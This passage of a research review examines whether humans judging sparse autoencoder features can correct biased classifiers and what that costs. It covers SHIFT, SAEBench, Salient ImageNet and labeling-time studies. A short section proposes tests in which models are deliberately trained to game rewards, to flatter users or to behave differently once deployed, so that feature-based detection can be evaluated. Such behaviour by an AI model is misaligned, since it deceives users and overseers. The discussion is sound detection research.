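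In 2025, critics followed this up by removing only some of the 55 rejected features. Removing just the 10 that came from the embedding gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, nearly as good as removing all 55. Removing just the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

If recognizing words is enough, a developer could delete those words. The critics removed pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies of male professors and female nurses, then trained a classifier on the remaining text. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the balanced set and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. They took the internal state from an earlier layer of Pythia than Marks and colleagues did. At the layer Marks and colleagues used, deletion gave 86.5%, which is worse than SHIFT with retraining but far better than the original classifier.

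The critics also trained a classifier without most of the language model, using only the average of each biography's token embeddings from a different model. With the gendered words deleted, this classifier reached 92.7%.

Success on Bias in Bios therefore does not show that anyone needs features. The critics concluded that this task, or any other task as simple, is a poor test of SHIFT, because a method that could only find features for specific words would also pass. They did not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. Of the published SHIFT results, they examined only those for Pythia, but they expected their criticism to apply to the Gemma results too because it concerns the data.

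SHIFT is still of some use here, because someone has to know that gender is the problem before deleting gendered words, and reading the features is one way to find out. But a simple count of the words that best distinguish the two groups of biographies would probably also have put "he" and "she" near the top. SHIFT is more promising when the unwanted signal doesn't correspond to a list of words.

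### Taking the person out

Most of the follow-up work turned SHIFT into an automatic score for comparing SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* defines the score as the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

S = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_best − A_original)

A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. By this formula, the human verdicts on Pythia would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. The researchers also added a second pair of professions, architects and journalists, and a set of Amazon reviews. In the reviews, the two entangled concepts are the type of product and whether the reviewer liked it. The unwanted signal is harder to delete from a review because people express approval in many ways.

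In one version, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the features in place of a human. For each feature, it was given five passages and the five words the feature promoted most, and it rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to each concept on a list. The researchers adjusted the instructions using 60 examples they had labeled by hand. Afterwards, the model's agreement with their labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The model tended to miss real relations, so the researchers counted any rating above 0 as related.

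The judge mattered little to the score, since scores with and without it correlated at 0.81. *SAEBench* adopted the version without a judge, in which a computer trains a probe to predict the spurious signal and removes the features that contribute most to that probe.

However, training such a probe requires knowing what the spurious signal is and having labels for it. SHIFT was meant for cases where neither is available. The language model judge has a milder form of this limitation, since it can only compare features with concepts someone has already listed. It also rates whether a feature is related to gender, which is closer to describing the feature than to judging whether the classifier should use it.

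In the experiments on Gemma-2-2B, the biased classifiers had mostly learned profession, so the researchers reversed the test and removed profession features to improve the prediction of gender. For professors and nurses, gender accuracy rose from 64% to 83%, while profession accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. This counts as a success under the test's scoring, but a person asked which features belong in a profession classifier would have called it damage.

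That reversal also shows how little ambiguous labels determine which signal a classifier learns. Marks and colleagues' classifier on the same language model had relied heavily on gender. The choice of signal depended partly on details such as how many examples the classifier processed at a time.

### What the automatic scores can support

*SAEBench* applied its score to more than 200 SAEs. For most designs, the score got worse as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. The researchers suspect that larger SAEs split a concept into more pieces, so removing a fixed number of features leaves more of the concept behind. If they are right, a person using a larger SAE would have to find and reject more features before the concept was gone. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, were the exception and generally improved with size.

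These comparisons now look doubtful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the scores in SAEBench, which he co-authored. He made artificial data from 16,384 known features, so he could build a perfect SAE, one whose features are exactly the true ones. When ten features were removed to compute the score, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When 50 or more were removed, better SAEs tended to score lower than bad ones. On a real language model, two of four SAEs scored lower as their training went on. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using this score.

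One possible reason is that the number of removals is fixed at ten. A perfect SAE might need only one feature for the spurious concept, so the other nine removals could only do harm. A person reading the features would have reason to stop after the first. Chanin's audit is therefore not evidence against SHIFT with a human judge, but it weakens the support the harder datasets seemed to give the method.

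The score also leaves out retraining. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which still used the score in November 2026, specifies that the biased probe is not retrained after the ablation. Under that rule, the verdicts in Marks and colleagues' experiment on Gemma would score 0.30, even though retraining raised the classifier's average accuracy to that of one trained on balanced data. A low score can mean that the wrong features were removed, or that the right ones were removed and the classifier hasn't yet adjusted to their removal.

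### Graffiti on freight cars

A better answer to the critics comes from images, where there are no words to delete. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues studied an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, a correlation nobody arranged for an experiment, and classifiers learn to treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car.

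The researchers took seven classes in which earlier work had found such a problem. For each class, they picked one image containing the spurious object, traced which SAE features led to the classifier's answer, and kept the three most important in each layer. For the freight car, the class feature drew on three features in the previous layer, which responded to graffiti, containers and wheels. A person could see that graffiti did not belong, and the researchers switched that feature off.

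They tested the classifier on images that showed the real object and images that showed only the spurious feature, such as graffiti without a freight car. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen image of the first kind a higher score than one of the second. Averaged over the seven classes, AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

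This is some of the best evidence, outside a constructed example, that a person can correct a classifier by judging its features. Rejecting one feature per class, found on one image, improved the scores on other images. But Kim and colleagues chose classes with known problems, so the people reading the features knew there was something to find. Judging features was again not the only way to fix the problem. SpuFix, an existing method that analyzes all the training images of a class, reached 0.917. Judging one feature per class achieved about four-fifths of that improvement with far less data.

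### Harder concepts to separate

Graffiti and gender are easy to recognize in a feature, but the concepts that matter for AI safety are often harder to tell apart. For example, a reward model might give higher scores to sycophantic answers, which tell people what they want to hear, because those answers were usually also correct in its training data. In 2025, the critics acknowledged promising results on harder data than Bias in Bios but considered the settings still fairly artificial. They knew of no work that had tried to separate a pair such as sycophancy and correctness in a reward model. The tests described here used professions, products and everyday objects.

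The critics proposed several more informative tests. Researchers could use SHIFT to improve a probe that detects deception, or to remove irrelevant features from a reward model and see whether a chatbot trained on it becomes less sycophantic. They could also deliberately train models to game their rewards or to behave differently once deployed, and check whether someone reading the features could tell these models from normal ones. Because SAEs take a lot of compute to train, the critics wanted each test to include a comparison with methods that need less, such as deleting words or training an ordinary probe.

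Sycophancy would be a harder test than gender at both steps that involve a person. Agreeing with the user is not sycophantic when the user is right, so a feature that is active on agreement could be described correctly and still be hard to judge. Rejecting it might make the reward model score flattery lower, or it might teach the chatbot to contradict users who are right.

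## Does a judgment made on a few examples hold for the rest?

Judging a feature saves work only if the inputs a person looked at resemble the ones they didn't. When Marks and colleagues switched off features in the biography classifier, they had to assume that a feature active on female pronouns in the passages they read was active on the same thing elsewhere.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, tested whether judgments made on a few examples hold for the rest in an image classifier. Crowd workers judged each feature from five images, and the study then used other images to check whether the feature still responded to the same thing. It nearly always did, but the check covered only a narrow range of strong activations. Later studies covered a wider range of activations and had more mixed results.

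### Five images and five workers

The features in Salient ImageNet are single neurons, not SAE features. They come from the last layer before the class scores in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. That layer has 2,048 neurons, so Singla and Feizi ranked them for each class by

importance of neuron j for class i = r̄_j(i) × w_ij

Here r̄_j(i) is the neuron's average activation on training images that the network assigns to the class, and w_ij is the weight connecting the neuron to the class's score. Keeping the top five neurons for each of 232 ImageNet classes gave 1,160 class-feature pairs.

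For each pair, workers saw the five images that activated the neuron most. A heatmap marked the region that activated the neuron in each image, and an altered copy exaggerated whatever the neuron responded to. The copies helped when a heatmap covered two things, such as a cougar and the wires in front of it. Workers then judged whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers reviewed each pair, and the majority decided. They marked 1,000 features as core, meaning part of the object, and 160 as spurious.

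The wording of the question affected workers' judgments. In an early trial, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog is still recognizable without them.

### What the 95% counts

ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class. For each of the 160 spurious features, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images of the class that activated it most (the top 5%). They showed five workers the five strongest and the five weakest of these 65, with heatmaps, and asked whether the heatmaps highlighted the same visual attribute in both groups. For 152 features (95%), most of the workers said yes.

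The 95% is therefore a share of features rather than of images. Workers looked at 10 of the 65 images for each feature, so the 55 they didn't see could include exceptions. Nobody ran the check on the 1,000 core features. Workers compared what the heatmaps showed but did not judge again whether the feature was spurious, so the original judgment holds for the other images only if the same attribute deserves the same judgment throughout the class.

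The potential saving is still large. The 1,160 verdicts took 5,800 individual judgments, and applying each verdict to 65 images covers 75,400 feature-image pairs, or 13 per judgment. The pairs include only 52,521 distinct images because one image can strongly activate several features. Only 10,400 of the pairs belong to features that went through the second check, which took another 800 judgments. For the other 65,000 pairs, the verdicts were assumed to carry over.

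The test was also fairly easy to pass. Every image came from the right class and activated the feature strongly, so the result does not cover weak activations. The network was trained adversarially, on images altered to fool it. This tends to make neurons easier to interpret, but such networks are less accurate than ordinary ones, and developers deploy them less often.

Singla and Feizi also warn that heatmaps may miss signals with no particular location in the image, such as gender or race. A follow-up, *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022), reports a possible exception in a hair-color classifier, where some neurons focused on faces instead of hair. The people in the images that activated these neurons most appeared to be of one race, and those in the images that activated them least appeared to be of another. Comparing the two sets of images revealed a signal that would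 have been hard to identify from the heatmaps alone.

### Checking a fifth of each class

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the verdicts to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a total of 5,000 class-feature pairs. They also checked the top 260 images per feature, or 20% of a class, this time including the core features. Workers saw 15 of the 260 images in three groups, ordered by activation and including the five weakest, and looked for odd images within each group and differences between groups.

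| Features | Pairs | Top images tested, share of class | Attribute stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious, first study | 160 | 5% | 95.0% |
| Spurious, follow-up | 630 | 20% | 86.8% |
| Core, follow-up | 4,370 | 20% | 96.5% |
| All, follow-up | 5,000 | 20% | 95.3% |

The overall figure is again about 95%, but mostly because 87% of the features are core. Among the spurious features, about one in eight failed. That failure rate matters more to anyone who wants to remove unwanted features, since they will act on the verdicts about spurious ones. The drop from 95.0% to 86.8% can't be attributed to weaker activations alone, because the follow-up also used more classes and a stricter test. One likely reason core features did better is that nearly every image of an otter contains an otter, while only some contain water. Further down the ranking, the images no longer contain water, and the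 neuron may respond to something else.

Some verdicts were uncertain even before they were applied to other images. Wang and colleagues show the five workers' answers for one neuron in the class Alpine ibex, a mountain goat. Three workers thought the neuron focused on the mountains and two thought it focused on the animal, so it counts as spurious. One different answer would have reversed the verdict for every image of the class.

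Judgments about a feature for one class also don't necessarily hold for other classes. The mountain neuron is spurious for the ibex but core for the classes "valley" and "volcano". Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of the spurious features were core for some other class. Switching such a neuron off for the whole network, instead of only for the class that was judged, would remove evidence the network uses to recognize other classes.

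### Putting the verdicts to use

Singla and colleagues used the core verdicts to train new classifiers. They added noise to the parts of each training image outside the core regions and penalized the classifier for being sensitive to those parts. Accuracy on images with noise everywhere except the core regions rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same (74.4% before, 75.0% after).

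This gives some support to the core verdicts. If the marked regions had left out something essential, learning to ignore everything else should have reduced ordinary accuracy. The training also worked even though it included unchecked heatmaps from images that activated a feature only weakly. But the gain of nearly 12 points is less informative than it looks, because the same neurons and verdicts determined where the noise went in both training and testing. A classifier trained to tolerate noise in certain regions should do better when tested with noise in those regions, even if some of the verdicts are wrong.

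Wang and colleagues used the spurious verdicts to rank the images in each class. An image's score is the average, over the class's spurious neurons, of

(r_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i

where r_i(x) is the activation of neuron i on image x, and μ_i and σ_i are its mean and standard deviation within the class. Pictures of otters in water rank high and pictures of otters on land rank low. The researchers ran 89 classifiers on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images in each of the 357 classes that had a spurious feature. All the classifiers did worse on the low-ranked images, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average across the classes.

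The features did not come from most of these classifiers, yet the classifiers had large accuracy gaps on many of the same classes. For a typical pair, the gaps across classes had a correlation of 0.69. So the features found in one adversarially trained network are informative about other networks trained on similar data. However, the gaps do not show that the features are spurious, because a core feature could produce a gap too. For example, the head is a core feature of otters, and ranking otter pictures by how clearly it is visible would probably produce a gap.

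Retraining is a better test of the verdicts. Wang and colleagues retrained the final layer of five classifiers on the 100 lowest-ranked training images of each class. The gap fell below 5 points, and overall accuracy dropped by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap. The classifiers could apparently rely much less on the rejected features and still work, as one would expect if those features were not part of the object.

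In 15.7% of the classes, classifiers were less accurate on the highest-ranked images than on the lowest-ranked ones. For car wheels, the difference was 54.2 points. The spurious feature was the body of the car, and many of the highest-ranked images show a whole car, so the classifiers presumably predicted "car". The workers had correctly judged that a car body is not part of a wheel, but the images also had a questionable label. So even when a judgment holds for new images, the feature may cause a different problem from the one the judge had in mind.

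### Do weak activations mean the same thing?

Researchers usually check a feature's description by showing people the inputs that activate the feature most and asking whether the description fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that this measures only the share of those inputs that contain the described concept. The description could still be wrong for inputs that activate the feature weakly, or the concept could appear in many inputs that don't activate it at all.

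Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tested descriptions of neurons in two image classifiers across all activation levels. For one classifier, a ResNet-50, they took neurons from the same layer as in Salient ImageNet. Crowd workers marked which images contained the concept in a machine-written description, and the researchers estimated how well those marks correlated with the neuron's activation over the whole ImageNet validation set. The average correlation was between 0.07 and 0.24, depending on the classifier, the method used to write the descriptions and how the researchers combined the workers' answers. Even a perfect description would score close to 1 only if the neuron behaved almost like an on-off switch.

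These low numbers do not contradict the 95%, because Salient ImageNet compared images within one class, while this study covered all classes, where a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Workers also made mistakes on about 13% of images in a trial, which lowers the correlations. But the results show how much a test can miss when it uses only strong activations within one class. The best-performing descriptions came from the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations.

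It is harder to say how much the weak activations matter. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) estimates that the 100 most activating images account for about 1.5% of a ResNet-50 neuron's total impact. Templeton and colleagues argue that an SAE feature's largest activations affect a language model's behavior most. Both can be true, because a strong activation has more effect on a single input, but the many weak ones add up. SAE features are also inactive on most inputs, so they can have fewer weak activations than ordinary neurons.

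Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well descriptions of four features fit about 1,000 activations of each feature. The descriptions fit the strong activations very well and the weak ones less well. For example, the feature for transit infrastructure was weakly active on instructions about which holes to use when assembling mechanical parts. The researchers had picked features that were easy to describe, so descriptions of other features may fit less well.

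*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a more systematic test, covering 56 SAE features in a small language model. Paulo and Belrose did the human part of the test themselves. Each trial had five short passages, four that activated a feature about equally strongly and one that did not activate it. They found the odd one out 65% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the other four passages came from the strongest part of the feature's activation range. Accuracy on the most interpretable features stayed above 75% even for weak activations, but on about one feature in seven it was below 30% overall.

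Passages that activate a feature weakly can have something in common without sharing what the strongly activating ones have. To check for this, Paulo and Belrose gave a language model five passages that all activated the same feature, one of them at a different strength. When four came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, the model picked out the weak one 51% of the time. This suggests that for many features, weak activations are recognizably different from strong ones. The difference may be only one of degree, such as a topic being mentioned in passing instead of being the main subject, and the same judgment could then still apply to both.

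Errors also matter more for some features than for others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs for language models and found that the features contributing most to the total activation were slightly harder to interpret than the rest. In a typical SAE, which has thousands of features, the ten most frequently active ones supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input. A success rate that counts every feature equally, such as the 95% figure, can therefore overstate how much of a model's activity the reliable judgments cover.

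### Inputs that fail to activate the feature

A judgment about a feature can also miss inputs it should cover. Suppose a developer uses a feature for harmful requests to trigger an alarm. Even if every passage that activates the feature contains a harmful request, the alarm is of little use if most harmful requests don't activate it. The developer would not discover this by looking at more passages that activate the feature.

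Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features in the language model Gemma-2-2B activate on new passages similar to ones that already activate them. For each feature, they gave another language model 15 activating passages and had it write ten similar ones. They didn't supply a description of the feature, so a bad description could not explain why a feature stayed inactive. Most features were active on most of the new passages. Of 1,347 features that had scored well on a standard test of interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

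The new passages might have been bad imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 passages that had failed to activate their feature with real activating passages and unrelated ones. People then compared each passage with the feature's known examples without knowing where the passage came from. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. Someone who judged a feature by its known examples would therefore have expected that judgment to apply to the failed passages too.

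About 6% of the interpretable features missed at least half of the new passages. The true share may be higher because the researchers left out features that were rarely active or needed a long context, which removed 79% of the features they sampled. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew wider in all seven designs they compared. Wider SAEs therefore give people more features to judge, but each judgment tends to apply to a smaller share of the inputs it was meant to cover.

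## How much human effort does judging features save?

Judging features saves effort only if it takes less work than labeling enough outputs to get an equally good result. In older studies where the features were single words or short phrases, people judged a feature three to five times as fast as they judged a document. A feature inside a neural network probably takes much longer to judge, and someone first has to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and pick out the features that matter. AI systems can now label outputs with little human effort, which removes much of the potential saving.

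### A break-even formula

Suppose a developer judges F features, spending time t_f on each, and setting up the tools takes as much effort as S hours of labeling. The alternative is to label outputs, at t_o each. The two routes cost the same at

M* = (S + F × t_f) / t_o

output labels, with all times in the same unit. If the developer would need more than M* output labels to get the same result, judging features is cheaper.

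Marks and colleagues judged 67 features to correct their biography classifier. If judging a feature takes two minutes and labeling an output takes one, those 67 judgments take as long as labeling 134 outputs, not counting setup. A 40-hour week of setup raises the break-even point to 2,534 labels. Spreading that week over ten tasks lowers it to 374 labels per task. Tasks can share an SAE and its feature descriptions, but someone has to judge the features again for each task because the judgments depend on the task.

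The savings also depend on how many people judge each feature. Singla and Feizi had five people judge each feature of their image classifier. With five judges per feature, 67 features would take 670 minutes of judging, and the break-even point would be 670 labels unless the outputs also needed several judges.

The formula expresses the effort of judging features as an equivalent number of output labels, but it doesn't give the number of output labels the task requires, which varies enormously. If gender and profession always coincide in the biographies, no number of labels is enough, so judging features is worth almost any amount of effort. If the data include some female professors and male nurses, a modest number of labels might be enough, and the work of reaching the 67 verdicts could be wasted. The formula also leaves out the consequences of mistakes in judging either features or outputs.

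### How quickly people judge words

The most direct measurements of t_f and t_o come from research on sorting text that predates SAEs for language models. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, timed eight people, six of them graduate students, on five sorting tasks, such as separating messages about baseball from messages about hockey. The features were words and phrases of two or three words. Participants viewed them one at a time and marked those that would help tell the categories apart. They took an average of 2.82 seconds per feature, compared with 14.31 seconds to read and label a document.

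Raghavan and colleagues tested the accuracy of these quick judgments against an oracle, a ranking of features computed from the correct labels of every document. Of the features that people marked as relevant, 58% were in the oracle's top 20, and people found 65% of that top 20. A classifier trained on 50 labeled documents scored lower on both measures, at 35% and 38%. Labeling 50 documents would take a person about 12 minutes, long enough to judge about 250 words.

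The researchers made the task easier by putting all 20 of the best features on the list, mixed with weaker ones. Preparing such a list for a new task would require already having the labels. Even so, the participants' judgments contained information that the classifier had not yet learned from its documents. The participants also agreed with each other fairly well, at 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

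Sometimes a person can judge a feature but not the output. One participant had no background in finance and kept confusing news about company earnings with news about acquisitions. She still found 14 of the 20 relevant words for the earnings category, and wrongly marked five others as relevant. She only had to decide whether a word was likely to distinguish the articles, which is easier than deciding which category an article belongs to.

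One participant didn't mark "ct" as relevant to earnings, and realized only while reading the articles that it stood for "cents". Participants rated features as slightly harder to label than documents, even though labeling features was much faster. Those who knew little about a topic found features very hard to label, because a single word provides much less context than a document.

### What the faster judgments buy

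Judging a word takes about a fifth as long as labeling a document, but total effort does not fall to a fifth when a person does both. Raghavan and colleagues used the participants' answers to simulate training in which a person labels one document and judges up to ten words per round. At the measured speeds, judging ten words takes 28 seconds, about twice as long as labeling the document.

For news about Hurricane Mitch, the extra time was worthwhile. The researchers scored classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. F1 was 0.60 after seven documents and the accompanying words, compared with 0.08 after 22 documents without word judgments. A classifier with few examples has trouble distinguishing this hurricane from others, since stories about all of them mention storms and damage, but a person can immediately point to the word "Mitch".

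On the other four tasks, judging 22 documents alone scored 0.03 to 0.11 higher than judging seven documents and up to 50 words. The 22 documents would take about five and a quarter minutes, and the seven documents with words about four. The saving on those tasks was therefore uncertain and at best modest. Judging more words stopped helping after about ten rounds, because the most useful words had usually come up by then.

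Druck, Settles and McCallum (2009), in *Active Learning by Labeling Features*, found a larger advantage on a task whose outputs take longer to label. Their classifier divided apartment advertisements into fields such as rent, neighborhood and contact details, so a labeler had to assign a field to every token. In short trials with real users, labeling a feature took 4 seconds, skipping one took 2 and labeling a token took 0.7. At that rate, labeling a typical advertisement of about 115 tokens would take about 80 seconds.

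Labeling the feature "call" as "contact" set the expectation that most occurrences of "call" should belong to the contact field. Training then adjusted the classifier until its predictions on unlabeled advertisements fit that expectation. In the process, the classifier also learned about words that tend to appear near "call", so one judgment influenced many tokens the labeler had never seen.

After ten simulated minutes of labeling, the classifier trained on feature labels assigned 74.6% of tokens to the right field, compared with 57.9% for the best classifier trained on token labels. On a second task, splitting the references in research papers into fields, the figures were 88.1% and 83.2%. The simulated labelers made no mistakes, unlike real people. But Druck and colleagues also tested three real users for ten minutes each, and all three got better results by labeling features than by labeling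 tokens.

Those users labeled for two minutes at a time, then waited four to six minutes for the classifier to retrain on feature labels, or three to five minutes on token labels. They could do something else while they waited, but a timing study that counts only the time spent labeling leaves out this delay.

In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) removed most of the delay with a simpler classifier that usually retrained in under a second. Five members of his research group each labeled three collections of text for six minutes, choosing whether to label words or documents. Labeling a word took 3.2 seconds, and labeling a document took 10.8. In 13 of the 15 trials, labeling both gave a better classifier than labeling documents alone.

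The users mostly labeled words for the first three minutes and then moved on to documents. Settles suspects that they had run out of words they could judge with confidence. In his simulation with news articles, accuracy fell when the labeler had to judge 100 words per category instead of 10, because it had to link words such as "south" to news about acquisitions. The break-even formula treats every feature as equally valuable, but the first few judgments may provide most of the benefit, and later ones can do harm.

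### Judging rules and giving reasons

More recent studies replace single words with richer features. In *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024) had a program propose rules for an expert to accept or reject. Some rules used a small language model to complete a sentence about each text. For example, if the model completed "Overall, the experience is" with "terrible", a rule would label the restaurant review negative. Such a rule can cover reviews that have no words in common.

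The researchers compared two ways of using 100 judgments across six datasets. Judging only examples gave an average F1 of 76.1 out of 100, while splitting the judgments evenly between examples and rules gave 82.8. Ten judgments split this way did about as well as 100 on examples alone. Leaving out the examples lowered the score to 78.2, so both kinds of judgment contributed.

They then raised the assumed effort of judging a rule until the mixed approach lost its advantage. On average, judging a rule could take up to 5.2 times as much effort as judging an example. The limit was 2 times for sorting questions by type and 9 times for restaurant and business reviews. These limits are measured break-even points that account for how much each kind of judgment improves the classifier.

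The experts in this study, however, were simulated by a program. It used the correct labels to check each rule, and accepted the rule if it was right on a large enough share of the examples it covered. A real expert would not have those labels and would have to estimate that share. In one example, the rule that "international" indicates world news looks reasonable but fails because the word is also common in business news.

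People can also give reasons while they compare outputs. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), Peng, Sun and colleagues asked 36 participants to choose between mushrooms that differed in six features, including color, smell and weight. One group only chose, another also compared the mushrooms on every feature, and a third did both and described which features mattered. The second group took significantly longer than the first, but the third did not. With only 12 people per group, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Participants also applied a scoring rule the researchers had given them, so they didn't have to work out their own reasons.

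Peng and colleagues used these reasons to create extra training comparisons without asking people more questions. If someone prefers a mushroom for its color and shape, then swapping the two mushrooms' weights should not change the choice. With four unmentioned features, one answer can yield up to 15 extra comparisons. The resulting reward models learned the scoring rule from fewer human answers, especially when only one or a few features mattered.

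*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much longer people took to compare clips from a driving game when they also gave a reason. Choosing the better of two clips took 7.36 seconds on average. When people also indicated whether a clip was unsafe, such as one where the car drove onto the grass, it took 7.88 seconds, about 7% longer. Training then gave more weight to choices that people had made for safety. The resulting car spent less time on the grass but also scored fewer points.

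The same experiment shows why time per label can be a misleading measure of effort. Simple labels, such as "good" or "unsafe", took 1.66 seconds each, but the best model trained on them needed 2,205 labels, or about 61 minutes of work. Giving 500 choices with reasons took 66 minutes. Beyond the first 20 minutes of labeling, models trained on choices scored better than models trained on simple labels that took the same total time.

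Giving a reason this way takes little extra effort because the person has already looked at the output. But the reason explains only that one comparison, so the reward model has to learn where else it applies. A judgment about an internal feature applies more widely, but the person must first find out what the feature is.

### Why a network's features take longer

A word needs no description, because the reader already knows what "pitcher" means and a program can find exactly which documents contain it. The reader only has to judge whether the word suggests baseball or hockey.

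A person has to infer the description of a feature inside a network from examples and may get it wrong. The assumption of two minutes per feature comes from the time it takes to read 20 passages of 25 words at 250 words per minute. That leaves no time to look at weak activations, check what happens when the feature is off, or think about a difficult verdict.

At two minutes each, network features take more than eight times as long to judge as documents took to label in Raghavan and colleagues' study, which reverses the earlier advantage of judging features. The participants in that study could have labeled about 562 documents in the time needed to judge 67 network features. This ratio is also above the average limit of 5.2 that Karamanolakis and colleagues found for rules, although the comparison is loose because they used rules to generate labels, not to edit a network.

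The time saved also depends on how long each output takes to judge. Sorting a short news article takes seconds, but checking a long computer program or a legal argument could take hours. If each output takes an hour to check, judging 67 features at two minutes each takes less time than labeling three outputs. Judging features could save the most time when outputs are slow to judge but the features are still recognizable from a few short passages.

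### The cost of finding and describing features

An SAE has to learn its features from a large number of internal states, and someone has to run the language model to produce those states. The people who labeled words didn't have to train anything to find the words.

As a rough estimate, running a model with 2 billion parameters takes about 2 billion multiplications per token. If the model's internal state at each layer is a list of 2,000 numbers, an SAE with 65,000 features needs about 130 million multiplications per token to compute the activations and as many again to rebuild the state. Training the SAE takes roughly three times that total, or 780 million, which is still less than running the model on the same text. Training 16 SAEs, one for each location that Marks and colleagues used in their small model, would take about six times as much computing as running the 2-billion-parameter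 model.

Developers can skip this work when other researchers have already published SAEs for the model they use. They would have to do it for a new or private model, and possibly again after further training changes the model's internals.

Describing the features can take much more work than training the SAE. Marks and colleagues had about half a million features in total. At two minutes each, one person would need about 17,600 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work, to read them all. The 34 million features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet would take more than 560 years.

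A language model can do this work instead, but careful testing is expensive when there are many descriptions. Movva and colleagues checked each description against 300 pairs of replies. If checking each pair costs a tenth of a cent, testing descriptions of 67 features costs $20, testing half a million costs roughly $160,000, and testing 34 million costs about $10 million. It is therefore much cheaper to find the features that matter to a task first and describe only those, unless many tasks will use the full catalog.

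### Choosing which features to show

Someone who looked through features at random would spend most of their time on irrelevant ones. This makes a large difference even when the features are words. *Active Dual Supervision* (Melville and Sindhwani, 2009) simulated a labeler of movie reviews who could give a useful answer for only 1,000 of 5,000 words, and so would skip four words, on average, for every one they labeled. At the speeds that Druck and colleagues measured, each useful judgment would take 12 seconds, about as long as labeling a document.

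A common way to choose examples for a person to label is to pick those the classifier is least certain about. When Melville and Sindhwani applied this to words, it did worse than choosing at random. The classifier was uncertain about words like "the" because they have nothing to do with whether a review is positive. Asking about the words it already associated most strongly with positive or negative reviews worked better, since a person could confirm or correct the association.

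Druck and colleagues got good results from a different method based on uncertainty. They looked for words that occurred where the classifier was unsure which field a token belonged to, and gave some preference to common words. Labeling one such word could settle many uncertain predictions at once.

Marks and colleagues picked out their 67 SAE features with an automatic ranking, which resembles asking about the strongest associations. The ranking kept about one feature in 8,000, so nearly all of the potential saving in human time depends on it.

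### Running costs per input

Labeling outputs to train a classifier takes human time once, while having a person review every output takes t_o for each one. At one minute per review, reviewing 134 outputs takes as long as reaching 67 feature verdicts. Judging features therefore seems to save much more effort when it replaces continuing human review than when it replaces training labels. In practice, though, the usual alternative to continuing human review is another automatic check.

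The table compares the extra computation for several checks, using the same imaginary model with 2 billion parameters.

| Check | Extra multiplications per token | Share of the model's own cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 2,000 | 0.0001% |
| One SAE feature, computed alone | 2,000 | 0.0001% |
| All 65,000 SAE features | 130 million | 6.5% |
| A second model of the same size that reads the output | 2 billion | 100% |

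Once a developer knows which feature to watch, reading it can take as little compute as running a probe, but only if the SAE computes each activation separately. Some SAEs keep only the strongest features on each token, so the developer has to compute every feature's activation to find out whether the chosen one is kept. Switching features off adds little compute, since it only requires subtracting their directions from the state.

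Deleting gendered words from the training biographies or collecting better output labels also adds no computation when the corrected classifier runs. Switching off SAE features does add computation, because the SAE, or at least the relevant part of it, has to run on every new biography.

### Cheap AI grading

The calculation so far assumes that people label the outputs. Peng and colleagues paid their participants $16 an hour, or about 27 cents per minute of judgment. At that rate, the 67 human verdicts cost about $36, as much as 134 human labels. If an AI system can grade an output for a tenth of a cent, the same money would buy about 36,000 AI labels. Few developers would judge features by hand just to save that much AI grading.

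AI systems can judge features too. If a model reads five times as much text to judge a feature as to label an output, 67 feature verdicts cost as much as 335 output labels. Both methods then need almost no human time, and which is cheaper depends on the cost of training the SAE and testing its descriptions. Karamanolakis and colleagues suggest replacing the experts in their own method with language models, which cost less than experts during training even if they would be too expensive to run on every input afterwards.

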